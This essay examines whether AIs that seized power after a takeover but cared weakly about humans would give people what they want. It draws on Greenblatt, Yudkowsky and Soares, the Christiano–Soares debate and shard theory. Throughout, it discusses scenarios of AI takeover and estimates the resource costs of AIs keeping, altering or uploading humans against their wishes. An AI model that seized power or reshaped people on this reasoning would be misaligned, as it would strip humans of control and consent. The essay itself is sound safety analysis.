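# Whether a weakly held care for humans would give people what they actually want

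## What is being asked, and what would count as a good answer?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence use "takeover" to mean AIs gaining effectively all power against the wishes of humans. Many expect that humanity would die soon afterwards, because AIs with other aims would have their own uses for the land, sunlight and matter that people depend on. Others think that such AIs might still care about people a little, and that this would be enough for humanity to survive, because looking after one planet's population would take very little of their resources. Even if the AIs did care a little, it is unclear what they would do about it and whether people would want the result.

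The simplest form of the hope is a comparison with horses. Cars and tractors took over most of the horse's work in the twentieth century, yet horses still exist, partly because some people like them. AIs that did not need humans might keep some for the same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligent AI with present methods, compare humans to horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* on the book's website. Horse numbers peaked around 1910 and then fell by more than 80 per cent. Some of the remaining horses still had farm work, and others gave rides to paying customers or belonged to people who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a cheaper and friendlier artificial horse would have reduced the number further. They argue that an advanced AI would have no use for humans,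 because it could rearrange the same matter and energy into something that served it better, so its only reason to keep people would be that it liked them.

An owner who likes a horse keeps it alive but still picks its stable, its work and its mate. Animals kept for their usefulness can fare worse. Chickens survive in enormous numbers, but If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* traces the misery of factory farms to executives who cared mainly about egg counts and chose the cheapest way to get them. A gentler version of the hope is that AIs would protect humans as conservationists protect wild species. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* replies that people's desire to conserve species is an accident of human psychology that AIs need not share.

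The question assumes that AIs already hold the power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines this situation as one in which AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. These AIs go egregiously against their developers' intentions, no other group of humans controls them, and they do not gain power through deals with humans that they then honour. People in that position have nothing to bargain with, and cannot strike, vote the AIs out or switch them off. Outsiders such as aliens might offer the AIs something in exchange for sparing humanity, a possibility Greenblatt takes seriously, but humanity would then be spared because the outsiders cared, not because the AIs did.

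The other assumption is that the many values these AIs have learned include a preference for outcomes they class as good for humans (the caring value). People disagree about whether it would exist. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85 per cent likely that AIs would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, including motives that come from trade. A reader who replied to him put the likelihood at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and at about 1 per cent for preferences that come from training. Assuming that the caring value exists sets this disagreement aside and leaves the question of what it would lead to.

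### Weight and content

An AI's care for humans has a weight, which is how much of its resources or other goals the AI would give up for it, and a content, which is what exactly the AI wants for them. The two can vary separately. An aunt who sends her nephew ten pounds a year to spend as he likes has a weak care with the right content. If a father remortgages the house to put his son through medical training the boy dreads, his care is strong but aimed at the wrong thing, and putting more money into the training would make things worse.

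Simple arithmetic suggests that an AI could care about people very weakly and still keep them alive. Suppose an AI gives weight *w* to the caring value and 1 − *w* to its other goals, which it satisfies in proportion to the resources it spends on them. Suppose also that a fraction *c* of all resources fully satisfies the caring value. Keeping people then adds *w* to the total value the AI gets and subtracts (1 − *w*)*c*, so the AI keeps them whenever *w*/(1 − *w*) is greater than *c*. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a weight of about a billionth would be enough.

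The result depends on the AI's care for people being easy to satisfy. If its value grew with every extra unit of resources, as it does for the other goals, the AI would spend everything on whichever goal counted for more, and people would get nothing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong warned against inferring a small share of resources from a weak preference, under the heading *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*. Someone replied in the same discussion that minds may care about more than how matter ends up arranged, since even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by total welfare, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

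Greenblatt's sceptical reader gives the example of an AI that values killing a person at −1, a star in human hands at +10 and a star in its own hands at +1,000. This AI would give up the Sun rather than kill eight billion people for it, but it would never give them a second star. Its care for humans is real, but it would ensure their survival and very little else.

How much an AI cares about humans determines whether it devotes even a billionth of its resources to them, but what it does with those resources depends on what exactly it cares about. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* centers on the distinction between an AI that has picked up part of what humans value and one that has picked up all of it at a low weight. Only the second kind would give people a small but good future once its other goals had enough resources. An observer can't infer what an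 AI cares about from its good conduct, since an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may do so for reasons that have little to do with people's good.

### Why a small caring value seems likely

Much of the optimism about weakly held care draws on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 to explain how human values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, and a learning process reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, so that similar thoughts become more likely. With repetition, this forms a friendship shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active when the friend is near and may be inactive otherwise.

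On this account, reward shapes values without itself being what is valued. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope compared it to a chisel. The host, Daniel Filan, brought up people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope answered that someone with one fixed value for eating biscuits and another for fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to hide anything from herself. If her values are shards, the behaviour makes sense, because the shards active while she plans her week favour a future without biscuits and steer her away from the sight that would activate competing shards. Pope describes human values in general as closer to negotiated coalitions than to a single final objective.

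*Shard Theory*, an overview written in a research training programme, applies the theory to machines as well, presenting it as a way to relate rewards to learned values in any system that learns by reinforcement. Developers reward language models for answers that people rate highly, so by this reasoning a model would learn many influences on its behaviour, each active in certain situations, and some would plausibly concern how people are faring. Having more of these influences makes it more likely that at least one favours humans. Training on human writing may help too. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that it could give a model about as much regard for humanity as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would probably not let die out if saving it required little of them.

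Shard theory gives much more reason to think that an AI would care about people than that its care would match what they want. Pope told Filan that the theory cannot rule out bad values, since some humans are evil and their values formed in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from whatever they encounter in training, a tendency they think is peculiar to humans. A shard's content also depends on the situations that formed it. If a model came to care about people by pleasing them in short conversations, that care formed in situations very different from a world the model controls.

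### Four standards for what people want

To judge what an AI's care for humans aims at, we need to compare it with what people want, which can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. This report leaves out morality as such and groups instructions and intentions as stated wishes, which leaves four standards.

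What people ask for can differ from what they actually want. Suppose an AI offers to grant any wish to a sixteen-year-old whose friends dropped her a week ago, and she asks never to feel lonely again.

Under the standard of stated wishes, the AI does what the girl says and alters her brain so that she never feels lonely, which also removes what would have led her to look for new friends. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An AI that followed the girl's intention instead of her literal words would avoid some such disasters, but not all, because people can intend things that are mistaken or harmful. A week after losing her friends, she may mean precisely what she says.

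The AI could ignore her words and go by her choices. Every night this week she has watched strangers' videos until two in the morning, so it would give her an endless supply. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. Gabriel lists several problems with relying on them. Many different sets of wants could explain the same behaviour. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Choices are also weak evidence of what people would want in situations they have rarely faced, and nobody has yet made choices in a world that AIs run.

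Some direct evidence on how words and choices compare comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). In the study, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another the instructions, and each predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did. When asked which of the two copies should act for them, people picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

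So people describe even their taste in small gambles imperfectly, and they don't know how far off they are. The experiment cannot show that choices are the better guide to what is good for someone, because Ellis and Huang scored both copies against further choices. Both copies were also wrong more than a quarter of the time, on questions where guessing would be right half the time.

A deeper problem with relying on people's words and choices is that a powerful AI could change both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if we judge an AI by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from the flourishing that comes with commitments people have thought about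 and remain free to revise. Preferences can also adapt to poor conditions without manipulation. People who had lived in an enclosure for three generations, for example, might say they liked it. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise includes adaptive preferences among the reasons why following people's choices is not enough.

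Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If the girl could see her life at thirty under each option, she would probably keep her capacity to feel lonely and ask for help finding new friends.

The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his volition, since he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends the idea to humanity as a whole. The AI works out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", and it acts where those wishes converge. The method of extrapolation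 must also be one that people would want.

He names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability in the answer, muddle is contradiction among the person's wishes, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now. The greater these are, the less the AI should act on the result, although it should need less certainty to heed a warning than to carry out a positive plan. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, the AI leaves the matter alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would then stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

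In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start out with this goal, whereas Arbital treats the proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Using it as a yardstick is less demanding, because we can ask whether people would endorse an outcome on reflection without building a machine to work out the answer. Yudkowsky also saw that meddlers could exploit it. He wrote that between humans, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He did not extend this to genies. In his view, a genie that warns Fred and then grants a wish that kills him has done something close to murder.

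Welfare, the last of the four, is what is good for a person, whether or not they want it. An AI aiming at welfare takes away the girl's phone, sends her to bed at ten and signs her up for a choir. Gabriel notes that people disagree less about welfare than about most moral questions, and that the usual lists include health, security, education, social relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. An AI whose idea of welfare left out autonomy could supply everything else on the list and would have no reason to ask the girl, or anyone else, what they thought.

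Informed preference is the most telling standard for people who have lost all power, because an AI could meet the tests of words and choices by altering the people, and could deliver most of what counts as welfare over their objections. But nobody can observe an informed preference. Nor does more knowledge guarantee wiser aims. Gabriel recalls David Hume's point that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any end, including self-destruction. For the other evidence, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sensibly suggests reading preferences as signs of people's underlying values rather than as targets in themselves. The test, then, is whether people would endorse their lives after takeover if they understood how those lives had come about and nothing had altered their wants to fit. What they say, what they choose and how they fare are all evidence of whether they would.

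A caring value might narrowly miss that standard and still do great harm. Fragility of value is the claim that strongly optimising a value slightly different from ours leads to outcomes we would find nearly worthless. Optimising here means searching possible outcomes for those that score highest. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so gives people the same best day over and over. Some theorems support the claim under stated conditions, but shard theorists doubt that a learned value would ever be optimised that strongly, and Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued at length over how closely the value must match ours.

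The hope can fail if the AIs preserve nobody, either because they give the care too little weight or because something other than living people better satisfies what they care about. It can also fail if they preserve people in a way those people reject. Which failure a case falls under may depend on what counts as death. In estimating deaths from takeover, Greenblatt counts people as dead if AIs change them, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences. He also counts people whom AIs turn into uploads, which are running computer emulations of their brains, if those people would not accept this on reflection.

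## Is the right kind of care a narrow target?

The fullest argument about how precise an AI's care must be took place in 2023, in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023). Soares argued in the essay that AIs would not share the human liking for a universe full of varied and happy minds unless someone managed to give it to them. Christiano accepted that, but he objected to the prediction, which he saw behind the essay and much of Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

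Neither of them thought a takeover would be safe. Christiano opened by estimating a roughly 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. They disagreed about how confidently anyone could rule out a takeover that didn't kill billions, and about what life would be like after one.

### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano argued that someone who cared about cows only as scenery would be just as happy with well-made cow-shaped objects. He thinks people also care, very slightly, about actual cows getting what the cows want, and would avoid doing something to a cow that it would find perverse if it understood. He called this kindness and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak creatures get what they want. He guessed that humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on whatever weak creatures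 happened to exist, with cows getting a small part of that.

Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. The only intelligent minds anyone has observed spend at least a million times as much, and he found it strange to be so confident that the next kind of mind would fall so far short. As with shards, a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and kindness at this level takes so few resources that neither evolution nor training would weed it out.

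One objection Christiano expected was that he was reasoning like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and paints the target around the hole. On this objection, every species has quirks and may wrongly suppose that other minds share them. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake about art, because humans ask whether AIs will like art only because humans like it. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, even if the species is not kind itself, so humans don't ask about kindness only because of their own character.

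Another objection, which Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky, is that people became kind through a series of accidents that an AI's history lacks. Humans had to trade favours, used empathy to predict one another, lived mostly among allies and acquired religions. Christiano replied that if ten separate things each add some kindness, then kindness is easy to get. A species that lacked a few of them would probably have others, and the total would vary less between species than if it all depended on one accident. Machine learning also has its own sources of kindness, since developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and in settings where kindness to humans is rewarded.

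Christiano was impressed by one counterargument, that training might remove an AI's kindness because it keeps shaping the AI as it gets smarter. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly stupid, and might have removed it if it had kept shaping them once they were clever. Christiano thought training would remove kindness only if kindness were a handicap in training, but he accepted that enough training on cases where it was a serious liability would eventually do so.

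Most of this is about whether an AI would care about people at all. Christiano's definition of kindness specifies the kind of care, which is concern for what the weak creature itself wants. If AIs were kind in this sense, people could expect to get something close to the life they would choose.

### Soares's reply

Soares thought that "kindness" had too many associations, so he called the quality "pseudokindness" instead. He first conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. His doubts were about whether an AI would satisfy those preferences in precisely the right way.

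Soares asked whether a pseudokind AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby age. The baby wants milk and warmth and has no view on growing up, so the AI could satisfy it by keeping it a contented baby for ever. Parents rarely consider this, because what they want for a baby goes far beyond what the baby wants. With adults, the AI would have to choose among stated wishes, revealed preferences, informed preferences and other interpretations of what they want, and the interpretation people need seemed to Soares to be a small part of that range. He accepted that a superintelligent AI could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubted that it would prefer that interpretation to the others.

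He also denied that humans are pseudokind. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, which fits better with his other values. Similarly, he guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it asked for. On this view, humans are kind, but they also have a strong urge to improve those they are kind to.

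The fish also show why a share of resources that seems too small to be worth withholding might still never reach its intended purpose. An agent that could spend a millionth of its resources on something may find a similar alternative that it likes better, and spend the millionth on that.

Some arithmetic shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an AI's care for humans has the weight of about a billionth that would be enough to keep people alive, and the AI can do this in two ways that use the same resources. In the first, people live as they want and the caring value is fully satisfied. In the second, the AI alters them a little to suit its other values. The caring value is then nine-tenths satisfied and the other values gain *g*, on a scale where 1 is everything they could ever get. An AI whose care has weight *w* will alter people whenever (1 − *w*)*g* is greater than 0.1*w*. If *w*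 is a billionth, any *g* above about one ten-billionth is enough. Even if the alteration left the caring value completely unsatisfied, *g* would only have to exceed a billionth.

So a weak care that keeps people alive, because the AI's other goals have so little use for their land, could still be outweighed by a faint preference about what people should be like. If all the AI's other goals concerned distant galaxies, it would have no such preference, and the weak care could decide how people lived. But an AI that learned from human writing and human ratings would probably have many preferences about people, such as wanting them to be polite, curious, or easy to help. If an AI has many miscellaneous preferences, as Christiano suggests, it is more likely that one of them is kind, but also that others interfere with it.

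A participant in the discussion raised a version of this with Christiano, asking why an AI that could have a trillionth part of kindness could not also have a trillionth part of enjoyment of its enemies' suffering, or of arbitrary power. The same person worried that readers would take "50 per cent" to mean that half of all takeovers end in small utopias. Christiano thought spite unlikely, because he could not see what an AI would gain from it during training. But he found it entirely plausible that an AI would have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want, and he agreed that a trillionth part of kindness does not directly imply a small utopia, since other preferences about humans might be stronger. He had meant to argue only against the prediction that AIs would kill people out of sheer indifference.

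### Help that people hate, and help they come to regret

Christiano answered the claim that humans would remake weaker creatures. He considers it common sense that people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures really disliked what they were doing. He thought a few utilitarians might press on, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them. He thought it "really misleading" to describe this as a precise and very rare form of caring.

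Soares replied that he had a different failure in mind. The creatures have inconsistent preferences. They agree to each step and do not hate the help, but they end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had worked out at the start what they would want on reflection. The sixteen-year-old who asked never to feel lonely again could reach the same altered state in twenty small stages and thank the AI after each one.

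Christiano thought this set the bar too high. He asked whether an AI that tried to help people would do something they considered as bad as death, and respect for their autonomy and existing preferences seemed to him enough to prevent that. He imagined a weaker species arguing about humans before humans arrive. One member says that humans gain nothing from murder and care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps they will leave the species a trillionth of the universe and let it get on with its life. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look and will impose a change about as bad as being murdered. Christiano clearly finds the first speaker more sensible.

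Christiano and Soares were therefore applying different tests. A life that people would never have chosen, but would still prefer to dying, passes Christiano's test and fails Soares's. Soares's test is closer to the standard of informed preferences. Even if Christiano is right about murder, that doesn't show that an AI would meet that standard.

### What each of them conceded

Soares restated Christiano's argument to check that he had understood it. Humans came to care at least a little about other creatures' preferences, in some intuitively reasonable way. Since humans are the only minds we have seen, we might start with a chance of about 50 per cent that this will happen again. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but should not lower it to 0.1 per cent, especially for a preference that may be incredibly weak. Soares suspected that the phrase "intuitively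 reasonable" hid much of the disagreement. He pointed out that plenty of teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and that some would commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. Someone who gave these teenagers that power would ruin them by fulfilling their preferences.

At first he guessed that, because there are so many ways to care about weak agents, people would most likely end up dead rather than altered, though he was unsure whether his confidence would go above 90 per cent. By the end he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI with more or less random values would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought preferences about existing agents might be common among minds, which could support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. He also considered adding footnotes to his predictions that everyone would die, to say that an AI might store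 people's brain scans and run them later, though he did not find this very comforting.

Christiano conceded less, partly because he had claimed less. He accepted that the difference between living people and stored scans mattered for an AI that was only a trillionth kind, but he thought nobody would need to die if it were a billionth kind. He also had other reasons for expecting deaths. AIs at war with one another might seize resources without regard for the people in the way, weak AIs might kill many people in order to win, and some AIs might want things for the Earth that humans could not survive. In rough estimates from the same year, he put the chance of takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent. These estimates do not cover how the survivors would live.

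On Soares's revised view, people are more likely to survive, but their survival is no more welcome. An AI that keeps people alive but warps them cares strongly enough to preserve them, but about the wrong things.

### The argument restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts from a distinction between partial human values and complete ones at a low weight. Complete values at a low weight are like a bread recipe made with a tenth of every ingredient, which gives a very small loaf. Partial values are like the full recipe without yeast, which gives a brick no matter how much the baker spends on the other ingredients.

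They grant the optimist a little more at each stage of their argument. They first suppose only that the AI has ended up with some drives that resemble human ones, perhaps something like curiosity and a wish to conserve. People who saw these drives in action might call them humane. Once the AI became superintelligent, it might pursue its version of curiosity without consciousness, and conserve a humanity it had edited to be more agreeable. It would have little use for people as a means to anything else, so they could flourish in a world it had reshaped only if their flourishing was part of the outcome it most wanted among those it could reach.

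Yudkowsky and Soares next suppose that the AI does have a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one among millions or billions, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They think the AI's other preferences would distort this one, and they compare this to human attitudes to nature. Many people want to preserve the natural world, but with enough power they would probably also get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and anaesthetise animals that insect larvae are eating alive. Their wish to preserve nature is mixed with pity and many other motives, so they would not preserve nature as it is.

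This is the same argument as the one about the fish, with a better example. Someone who rids the world of malaria mosquitoes does not feel that she has betrayed nature, and an AI might feel as little guilt about editing people. The comparison is weaker in another way, because people, unlike mosquitoes, can say what they would like instead. Christiano's point about helpers who change course applies here as much as it did to the fish.

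Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares set the distortion aside and ask what the phrase would mean to an AI. "People" might cover nearly all living things, in which case the AI would build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. "What they want" might include every careless wish, or the spite people feel as well as the love. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let it develop while nudging it in directions the AI prefers. They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. They think such possibilities rarely occur to us because we are used to other humans, who share so many of our values that an innocent-sounding wish seldom goes wrong.

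Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that nobody would have to list every human desire and give it the correct weight. In principle, an AI could have a goal that is defined by whatever humans are trying to do, or by their informed preferences. Giving an AI good values would then be no harder than getting it to adopt such a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are nowhere near achieving this, since developers grow AIs through training and do not design their motives. But such a goal has far fewer parts to get right than human values as a whole.

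### How could anyone measure the target?

Yudkowsky and Soares show that there are many ways for an AI to miss the right kind of care, but this does not establish how likely a miss is. A decent darts player hits the board almost every time, even though the wall around it is much larger. To judge how likely an AI is to have the right kind of care, we would also need to know how the values of AIs that people actually build are spread over the possibilities. One commenter made this objection to talk of a vast space of possible minds, arguing that most of them may well be alien and unfriendly, but developers do not pick among them at random.

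Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show the same gap mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They model an AI whose values differ from human values on at most a set share of possible outcomes. They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, and training leaves room for error about even one outcome, then some set of values within that limit would lead to the worst outcome when strongly optimised. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains run straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. An AI that agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 will choose the crash.

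The theorem proves that such an AI is possible. How likely it is depends on how errors arise. Suppose the AI misjudges exactly one of the four settings, each with equal probability, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. It will choose the crash only if it misjudges the crash and rates it above 0.9, which happens one time in forty. Now suppose there are twenty switches, and so about a million settings, none of which people rate above 0.9, and the AI misjudges 1 per cent of them in the same random way. It will rate about a thousand of the misjudged settings above 0.9, so it will almost certainly choose one of them. If most settings cause crashes, the one it chooses probably will too.

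Errors that follow a pattern can be harmless. An AI that rated every setting too low by the same small amount would disagree with people about nearly all of them and still make the right choice. The target is narrow if an AI's errors about human good are numerous and unrelated, but it may be quite wide if the errors are all in the same direction.

Soares has long expected the unrelated kind. His earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human niceness is full of specific details, and that a very dissimilar mind filling in those details in its own way would probably end up with something few humans would call nice. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that AIs would be so dissimilar. They learn from a vast amount of human writing at the start of their training, so they have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty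 early. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make humans aim at spreading their genes as such, because until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness. An AI that has the right concept may form its motives around it, though Carlsmith adds that it could also understand the concept without being motivated by it.

Carlsmith accepts the fragility of value for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes with great force, except for AIs that put non-trivial weight on something that is exactly right. The hope that a weakly held care would give people what they want depends on that exception, and on "non-trivial" including a weight as small as a billionth. Much of Carlsmith's optimism comes from a plan to build AIs that refuse to seize power, which does not help people once a takeover has happened.

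An AI has less to get right if people supply the details of what is good for them. Someone replying to Soares in 2023 said that doing right by a person means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me". The footnote's goal, which points at what humans want, uses the same idea. An AI using this definition would not need a correct theory of human good, but it would still have to settle who counts as a person, which wants are genuine and what to do when people disagree. If each question had five plausible answers, there would be 125 combinations, and an AI that chose at random would rarely find the right one. An AI that had learned what people ordinarily mean by such words would do much better than chance, though perhaps not well enough to be trusted with control of the world.

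Someone else argued that the target must be narrow because alignment, the task of making AIs pursue what people intend, is so hard. If an AI wanted, even slightly, to respect what existing people really prefer, developers would have solved most of the problem and would only need to make that preference stronger. Christiano replied that humans have a small preference of this kind, so it can evidently arise without anyone aiming for it. The first argument also assumes that a good motive is easy to strengthen, but a smoker who slightly wants to quit has the right desire and still finds it hard to make that desire strong enough.

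Even if an AI starts with the right kind of care, that care might change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Christiano that he expected ideas like kindness to break down as an AI grew more powerful and reflected on them, and that the AI might end up with no special concern for the beings who happen to be alive. Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness in it would foresee a horrifying result and steer its development away from it. Habryka replied that the result would horrify him but not necessarily the AI. His reply seems right as far as it goes. An AI that protects its idea of kindness will also preserve the errors in that idea, so steering its development this way helps people only if the idea was already close to theirs.

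### What one example can show

Christiano's estimate rests on a single observed case, and how much that case should count depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose Anna and Ben both start out thinking that a new type of mind is very unlikely to be kind. Anna is certain that exactly one type of mind in a hundred is kind, for accidental reasons. Ben is 99 per cent sure of the same thing, but leaves a 1 per cent chance that some general cause makes nearly all minds kind. Then they observe humans and find them kind. Anna learns nothing about the next type of mind and still gives it a 1 per cent chance of being kind. Ben now finds his two theories about equally likely, because kind humans were about a hundred times more likely if there is a general cause, so he gives the next type of mind about a 50 per cent chance.

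A small difference in starting beliefs can therefore produce roughly the gap between Soares and Christiano. Someone who has seen that humans are kind can put the chance of AIs caring near zero only if they are almost certain that human kindness was an accident. Soares's account of the contingent details of niceness is evidence that it was, but it is hard to see how it could justify near-certainty. Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether AIs will care a little about what weaker beings want.

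Humans are a more doubtful example of the right kind of care. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own resources to end it, which made them unusually kind by Christiano's definition. But although they liked chickens, they would not have minded a future without any, and did not think that adding chickens could improve a perfect world. They told Christiano that his one known example was not as benevolent as he thought. Others observed that humans spend far more on acting against animals' preferences, mostly by eating them, than on satisfying those preferences. This is consistent with Christiano's figure of a millionth, but it is still bad for the animals.

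Christiano might say that chickens cannot tell anyone what they want, and that he had in mind a weaker species that could communicate clearly. Human history has some closer cases. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the governments of Canada and Australia took many Indigenous children from their families to be raised or schooled under settler control, and many of the officials involved believed they were helping. The parents could say clearly that they hated it, yet the practice went on for generations. One could object that these governments also wanted land and a uniform nation, so they were never simply trying to help. But Soares's argument would predict that the wish to help would be mixed with other wishes that changed what the help consisted of.

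Such practices ended partly because the people who suffered them, and their descendants, gained enough influence to force a change. A participant in a later discussion of the Soares and Christiano exchange argued that people today care for one another better than people did in the Middle Ages because generations of victims of bad care pushed back, and the carers had to take notice. Language models get some such pushback in training, when people mark down answers they dislike. After a takeover, people could still complain, but the AIs would no longer have to listen.

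## Which ways of keeping people alive would a small budget buy?

In the second half of the twentieth century, many American libraries photographed their old newspapers onto microfilm, which took up far less shelf space, and threw the paper away. The librarians wanted to preserve the newspapers and believed they had, because they valued the text and the film kept it. Readers who valued the colour printing or the paper itself lost what they cared about.

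An AI that cares only weakly about people might devote very few resources to them. It would then choose the outcome that uses the least and still fits its idea of preserving humans. If that idea requires living bodies on a living planet, the AI must either devote enough resources to maintain both or let people die. If it accepts uploads, it has no reason to maintain a planet for them.

### The price of waiting

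In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares the resources needed for three ways of keeping people alive. Leaving Earth intact would take the most, though probably less than a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters while industry boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere would take less. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less.

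Nearly all of what the AIs would lose by keeping people alive comes from delay. When a reader of the Redwood Research notes asked what supporting people indefinitely would take, Greenblatt replied that giving them a star after a few decades would use far less than 10<sup>-20</sup> of the total resources. But if the AIs avoid wrecking the planet, or stop to move people out of the way, they start spreading through space later, and by then the expansion of the universe has carried more galaxies out of their reach.

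A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year, which shrinks the reachable volume by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or 0.18 billionths. By this rough calculation, giving up a billionth of that volume would allow a delay of about five and a half years, and giving up a trillionth would allow about two days.

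Greenblatt's estimates of the delays, some of which come from his replies to readers, mostly fit this calculation:

| Option | Delay to expansion | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | Under three years, probably under one | Probably under a billionth |
| People moved into shelters | Under a year, probably under a month | Less than for an intact Earth |
| People kept only as uploads | As long as it takes to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth |

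The figure for uploads is the least reliable, because the AI would have to scan everybody within about two days to keep its losses to a trillionth. Greenblatt told a reader that scanning people and moving them into shelters would cause comparable delays, in which case uploading people would save the AI very little over sheltering them.

Even a very small saving could decide what happens to people, though. Suppose shelters would use 15 trillionths of the AI's resources, about as much as it would lose from a month's delay, and uploads would use one trillionth. If the AI's care for humans has a weight of a billionth, that is enough for either. If both satisfy its care equally, it will upload everyone and use the 14 trillionths it saves for its other goals. If it cares about people in a way that counts uploading them against their will as killing them, it will build the shelters. Greenblatt expects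 something like the second kind of care. He thinks it quite natural for an AI not to upload people who consider it death unless there is no better option, because keeping them physically alive takes so little extra.

If the AI's care for humans has a weight of only five trillionths, it will not build shelters, however accurately that care matches what people want. It could offer to upload people, but it would not provide any way to save those who regard uploading as death.

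Some of the AI's other preferences could also give it more to lose by leaving Earth alone. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that if tiny motives count, they might include a wish to make Earth more beautiful, restore its ecosystems or enlarge its economy, and that acting on these could kill everyone. Greenblatt answered that an AI could use few resources to keep people alive while doing something else that destroyed the planet. That seems right about survival, but it means an AI with almost any use for Earth would have a reason to move people off it.

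Another reader pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as it cares about people. It would then have many more creatures to rescue and would have to separate them from the ecosystems they depend on. This would take more resources, so an AI that gave this wider care only a tiny weight might not save anyone.

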